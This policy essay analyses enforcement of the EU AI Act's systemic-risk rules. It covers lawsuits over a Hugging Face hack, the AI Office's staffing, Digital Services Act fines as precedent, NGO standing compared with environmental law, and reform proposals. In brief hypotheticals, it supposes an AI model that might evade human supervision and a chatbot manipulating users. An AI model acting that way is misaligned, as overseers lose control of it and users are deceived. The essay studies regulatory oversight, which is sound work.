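LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not suing. Hugging Face has publicly demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In Europe, Hugging Face could not sue under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company, but it could probably sue under national tort law. A company may still prefer to negotiate with an important firm in its industry, so relying on direct victims to sue can leave serious breaches unpunished.

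California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In September, Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reported. These requests are closer to an order to redo an assessment, but they come from public officials rather than outsiders.

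### Why compensation cannot replace a new assessment

Suppose a company releases a model without testing whether it could help someone attack a water system. A resident who wants compensation has to wait for an attack, then prove that the attackers used the model and would have failed without it. If she relies on the missing assessment, she has the same problem as the homeowner in *Leth*, because the company might have assessed the risk properly and released the same model anyway. If she wins, the company has to pay her but may not have to carry out the assessment. By contrast, when a court annuls a development consent, the project stops until the authority decides again.

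The threat of damages encourages companies to be careful, but it works badly for very large harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much on tests and safeguards that removed the risk. If the company has only €5 billion, its expected liability is €5 million, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend more. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between expected damage and expected liability, if any insurer offered enough cover.

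An injunction could forbid a company to supply a model until it has properly assessed the risks, which would be more like annulling a development consent. A consumer organisation or a Dutch foundation would have the best chance of obtaining one. But the judge would have to decide what a proper assessment should include, perhaps while the AI Office was examining the same model. In competition law, national courts must not contradict a Commission decision and may have to wait for a pending one. A judge in an AI case would probably be just as cautious if the Commission had opened proceedings, but would have less reason to wait if it had done nothing.

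## Does the lack of third-party standing weaken the systemic-risk rules?

The case for giving outsiders more access to the courts starts from the possibility that the Commission will do nothing about a serious breach. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If only one public authority can enforce a law, it will leave serious breaches unpursued.
2. Outsiders who can go to court correct this.
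3. Outsiders have no comparable power under the AI rules.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lack of it.

The conclusion that the rules are weaker follows only if all four premises are true. For instance, if large fines deterred companies as well as lawsuits do, it would matter little that outsiders can rarely sue.

### How much the AI Office can handle

Many of the AI Office's staff do other work, such as promoting AI research and innovation. Its AI safety unit supervises the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit's staff at 36, while the parliamentary answer that Agence Europe reported puts it at just over 40. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

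With help from the Office's lawyers, these people have to read Model Reports and incident reports, check more than 30 companies' replies to the August requests for information, test models, and build cases that will survive an appeal. Christoph considers the Office significantly underresourced for this. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would make the present safety unit about four times as large, although the whole Office already has more than 140 people.

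The Office has also had trouble filling posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that it had no head of AI safety from June 2024 until December 2025. It also had no lead scientific adviser then, though Mätzler notes that it has since appointed one. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff left for the institute, which tests models but does not enforce any law.

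On the other hand, the Office has few companies to watch. If 5 to 15 providers have the systemic-risk duties, as the chairs of the code's drafting assumed, a unit of 40 has about three to eight people for each provider, and a unit of 160 would have about 11 to 32. The Commission has far fewer staff for each quarry, bypass or other project that needs an environmental assessment in the 27 member states. Its officials may never hear of a local project that went ahead without one, but they already know about the leading AI models.

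The more likely harm from a shortage of staff is that the Office reads a Model Report but has nobody with the time or experience to see that a crucial evaluation was too easy. There would also be far fewer staff for each model if hundreds of models passed the computing threshold.

### Political pressure and the record on online platforms

A regulator with enough staff may still hesitate for political reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. The article also found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible costs if other countries did not follow. The American government opposes international regulation of AI, and President Trump has called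 AI's existential risks a "hoax".

Members of the European Parliament are pushing the other way. Axel Voss, a German ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). JURIST reported that OpenAI had told EU officials about the incident. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI told the officials at the same time as the public or later.

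None of this shows that the Commission has dropped an AI case under pressure. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives a better idea of how it behaves. That law requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has issued at least three fines under it.

| Platform | Commission opened proceedings | Latest result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---:|
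| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| Meta, over scam adverts | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months |

*Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only the fines against X and Temu. It omits the fine against AliExpress, the largest so far according to *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (South China Morning Post, 2026). *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) gives the amount in euros.

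The Temu case is the closest parallel to the AI rules, because the Commission fined the online marketplace for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. An independent testing organisation bought goods from the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu disagrees with the decision, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026).

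The Commission is therefore willing to punish a large technology company for a bad assessment without waiting for a customer to prove that it caused an injury. It is also slow. The duties had applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, and the first fine came more than two years later. Christoph notes that the team behind these cases was larger than the AI Office and had years of experience in competition law, so the first AI cases may take even longer.

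Two of the three fines went to marketplaces with Chinese roots, and the American company received the smallest. Three cases are too few to show political bias, and nobody can tell from a list of fines how many serious breaches the Commission decided not to pursue. The Commission will probably miss or drop some serious breaches of the AI rules, as most regulators do, but the evidence so far does not show that it will do so often.

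### When the authority is the lawbreaker

Third parties correct some failures of public enforcement. German NGOs won about half of their environmental lawsuits, and the Commission would probably not have brought all of those cases itself.

But environmental law has a greater need for outsiders who can bring a case. A council that approves a bypass without an assessment has itself broken the law, and sometimes it is also the developer, so it is unlikely to cancel its decision unless someone challenges it. The AI Office does not approve models, so if a company skips an evaluation, it is the company that has broken the law, and the Office has no obvious reason to hide that.

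That is a serious objection to copying the environmental system, although the AI Office may still want to protect its earlier judgments. Suppose the Office reads a company's Model Report in March, asks two questions and takes no further action. In September criminals use the model to shut down a port, and the Office learns that the report left out the test that would have revealed the danger. A case against the company would also draw attention to what the Office missed in March. The Commission has also endorsed the code of practice, so it would find it awkward to argue that a company could follow the code and still break the law.

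The Office also depends on good relations with the companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. The Commission has said that signatories of the code will receive "increased trust", while other companies can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph. This is reasonable for a small office, since friendly companies usually answer questions faster than hostile ones. But officials may be reluctant to open a case against a company whose help they will soon need.

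These motives are weaker than those of a council defending its own unlawful decision, and there is no public evidence that the AI Office has acted on them. They still affect which kind of standing would help. If the Office might protect itself, outsiders need a way to challenge it in court. Letting them sue AI companies directly would be more useful if the Office were willing to act but had too few staff.

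Outsiders can also improve enforcement without going to court. The Commission used information from third parties in its case against Temu. Its preliminary findings against Meta drew partly on complaints it received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Platform users and organisations acting for them can complain to these national regulators under the Digital Services Act. The systemic-risk rules for AI give ordinary users no such right to complain.

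Stanciuc reported that consumer groups filed complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google in May 2026. By then the Commission's case against Meta had been open for two years, so it is hard to say how much difference the complaints made. Meta rejects the findings.

### Why lawsuits over AI models would be harder

Outsiders have much less power under the AI rules than under environmental law. An NGO cannot make the Commission answer a complaint about systemic risk, and it is unclear whether it could sue a company in a national court. Even with full standing, though, an NGO would face difficulties that residents challenging a motorway do not, and lawmakers would have reason to be cautious about granting that standing.

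The most basic difficulty is that much of the evidence is secret. Residents can read the developer's whole report before the authority decides, whereas an AI company sends its Model Report to the AI Office in confidence. Under the code, signatories publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. An NGO might notice that the summary omits a risk, but it would be much less likely to discover that the company had tested for a risk with questions that were too easy.

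A court could order the company to disclose the full report, but companies would resist. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology firms, already considers confidential files too weakly protected in the Commission's own proceedings. An NGO can also test a released model itself, much as the Commission's shoppers tested Temu's chargers. But it would be testing the model with its safeguards on, and would learn little about how well the company protects the model from theft.

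Technical complexity is a problem mainly when the parties disagree about the quality of an assessment. Judges in environmental cases already deal with technical subjects, and they do not have to be hydrologists to see that a report has no chapter on groundwater. A missing AI evaluation would be similarly easy to spot. But if the parties disputed whether a test for dangerous cyber abilities was good enough, the judge would probably defer to the AI Office.

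Competitors might also sue to delay a rival's model. Suppose a new model would earn its provider €2 million a day. A competitor that spent €1 million on lawyers and obtained a 30-day suspension would cost the provider €60 million in revenue, even if the case later failed. Courts could deter this by making claimants cover the losses from an unjustified suspension, but few NGOs could afford the risk. A better solution would be to let only recognised non-profit organisations sue and require them to disclose who paid for the case.

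Delay is a stronger objection for AI models than for roads, because after two years of litigation the road will still be there but the company may have replaced the model. A judgment might still be useful as a precedent, and a quick suspension would matter a great deal. The Commission's own cases have the same problem with delay.

### Whistleblowers, expert alerts and large fines

The AI rules have some substitutes for lawsuits, and these substitutes are better in some respects. An anonymous insider can tell the AI Office about a skipped evaluation that an NGO with the right to sue might never discover. The scientific panel can handle technical questions that most judges could not, and it can send an alert without first spending two years in court.

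But engineers' reports and panel members' alerts both go to the AI Office. If the Office takes no action, neither gives the person who sent it the right to have a court review that choice. These channels are therefore much more useful when the Office lacks information or expertise than when it does not want to act.

Large fines can deter companies even when the chance of getting caught is low. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could earn an extra €20 million by skipping an evaluation and releasing its model a month early. Its maximum fine would be €300 million. If it expected to pay that much, a 7% chance of a fine would make the shortcut unprofitable. If it expected to pay only a fifth of the maximum, €60 million, the chance would have to be more than one in three.

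The chance of being fined matters as much as the size of the fine, and that chance depends on the Commission. A company with good reason to think the Commission will not open a case has little to fear from a large maximum fine.

For some products, the Digital Services Act provides another way to enforce similar duties. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law, so OpenAI must also assess the service's systemic risks. The maximum fine is higher than under the AI Act. In an analysis summarised by Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers this law the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and children. The Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train their models, so it would not help much if a company failed to protect a model's weights from theft.

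The substitutes for third-party standing deal fairly well with breaches the Commission does not know about, so the premise that nothing makes up for the lack of standing is too broad. However, none of them deals with a breach that the Commission knows about and ignores.

### A risk assessment that leaves out a required risk

Suppose a company that has signed the code of practice releases a model on 1 February 2028. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, but the company left out one, loss of human control, because its previous model had never tried to evade supervision. An AI safety NGO notices the gap in the published summary and writes to the AI Office on 1 March.

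Because the code is voluntary, the Commission would have to prove that the company breached Article 55, not just the code. But the company could no longer cite the code in its defence, and it would need another good reason for leaving the risk out.

Under present law, the NGO has no formal right to complain, so its letter has no special legal status. The Office has the full Model Report and may already have noticed the gap. If all goes well, an official calls the company, which completes the assessment by June, though the public might never hear about it.

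If the company refuses, the Temu case suggests how long a formal one could take. The Commission sent Temu its first request for information in June 2024 and fined it in May 2026. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to put things right, which included a new risk analysis, and the company then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). On the same 32-month timetable, a request to the AI company in March 2028 would lead to an interim assessment in November 2030.

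The Commission could move faster by asking for the missing assessment under Article 93. It could also decide that the omission was unimportant and do nothing. The NGO would then have almost no chance of getting the EU's courts to review that decision.

Suppose that recognised NGOs could complain as people with a legitimate interest can in competition law, and that the four-month target for a first response were a binding deadline. The Office would have to tell the NGO by 1 July whether it intended to pursue the complaint. If the Office planned to reject the complaint, the NGO would have four weeks to respond.

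On 1 September the Office formally rejects the complaint, saying that the company's cybersecurity tests covered most of the same behaviour. The NGO has until 11 November to challenge the rejection in the General Court. As in *Automec II*, the judges would review only how the Office had examined the complaint and the reasons it gave. They would annul the rejection if the cybersecurity tests had nothing to do with loss of control.

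If the court took 20 months, it would rule in July 2030. The Office would then have to reconsider a complaint about a model that the company had probably retired, and it could reject the complaint again for a better reason. The main benefit would come earlier, because by the summer of 2028 an official would have to explain in writing why the omission did not matter, knowing that a judge might read the explanation. An official without a good reason would probably find it easier to make the company do the assessment.

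Court review like that in environmental law would require a public decision that a court could annul. For example, if the AI Office had to confirm before a model's release that the company had assessed every required risk, an NGO could challenge the confirmation and ask the court to suspend it. If the court followed the case law on environmental assessments, the NGO would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that a full assessment would have changed anything.

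A judge might suspend the confirmation by the end of April. If the company took six weeks to assess the missing risk and the Office promptly confirmed the result, the model could be back on the market in late June. Until then, downstream providers would have to find another model or switch off their products. If the company had already published the model's weights, the suspension would achieve much less because other people would have copies. The new assessment might also conclude that the risk was acceptable, just as an authority can approve the same bypass again after studying the groundwater.

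This would be by far the quickest way for the NGO to force a new assessment, but it would need a much larger change in the law than a new complaint right. It would also make the AI Office more like a planning authority. If the Office confirmed an incomplete assessment, it would itself be breaking the law, and outsiders would have the same reason to sue it as they have to sue a council that approves a road without an assessment.

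Court review would have less of an advantage if the company had assessed loss of control badly instead of leaving it out. The NGO would then have to persuade a judge that the tests were inadequate, probably against the advice of the AI Office's specialists. A complaint right might work almost as well here, because it would at least make those specialists respond to the NGO's evidence.

### What reformers have proposed

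Most of the proposals would strengthen the Commission. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement. This plan and the call for 160 staff both address the risk that a sole enforcer will not pursue serious breaches. More staff would help whether or not outsiders gained new rights, since the Office needs people to read complaints. But a larger Office might be just as reluctant to reopen a matter it had already settled with a company.

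Böswald recommends that the AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services Act team connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk classification. This would also help regulators catch breaches they might otherwise miss, and make the Digital Services Act a better substitute for lawsuits. For example, if the Digital Services Act team learned that ChatGPT was manipulating users, the AI Office could check whether OpenAI had tested the underlying model for manipulation.

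In spring 2026 the Commission published draft rules on evaluations and fines for comment, and both civil society and industry responded. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the draft. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), makes seven recommendations intended to make evaluations rigorous and independent and enforcement effective. Better evaluations would help the Commission find breaches, but they would not give an NGO any power over what the Commission did next.

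CCIA Europe mostly wanted stronger protection for providers. The European Commission met some of its requests in the final regulation:

| What CCIA Europe asked for | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14 days | At least 21 days |
| A way for providers to object to an outside expert | Providers can object in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment |
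| No interim measures | The Commission can order them |
| Reopening of closed cases only for significant new evidence | The Commission can also reopen them for other reasons, such as a broken commitment |
| No right for complainants to comment before a case closes | Downstream providers can comment if their complaint started the case |

Some of these requests were reasonable. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has good reason to ask for more than 14 days, and it may know of links between an expert and a competitor that the Commission has missed.

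The request to remove complainants' right to comment was less convincing. Granting it would have widened the gap between the AI rules and environmental law by taking away one of the few rights outsiders have. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission should decide on the evidence it has, but a customer who uses the model every day may know that the provider's promised solution does not work. The Commission can still close a case after hearing the complainant.

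Other proposals concern compensation. Uuk reports that Voss has criticised the EU for neglecting AI liability and that other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act. Such provisions could give victims a clearer right to sue and companies another reason to be careful. They would therefore address both outsiders' lack of power and the lack of substitutes. They would do little for the NGO in the example, because it has suffered no damage and wants the company to complete an assessment.

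None of these proposals would let an NGO challenge the Commission's refusal to act on a systemic risk. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to create that right. In the meantime, the Commission could promise to answer well-documented reports from recognised NGOs within three months and give its reasons, much as it has already promised whistleblowers feedback. An NGO probably could not enforce this promise in court, but the Commission could make it without a new law, and a unit of 40 people could handle the work.
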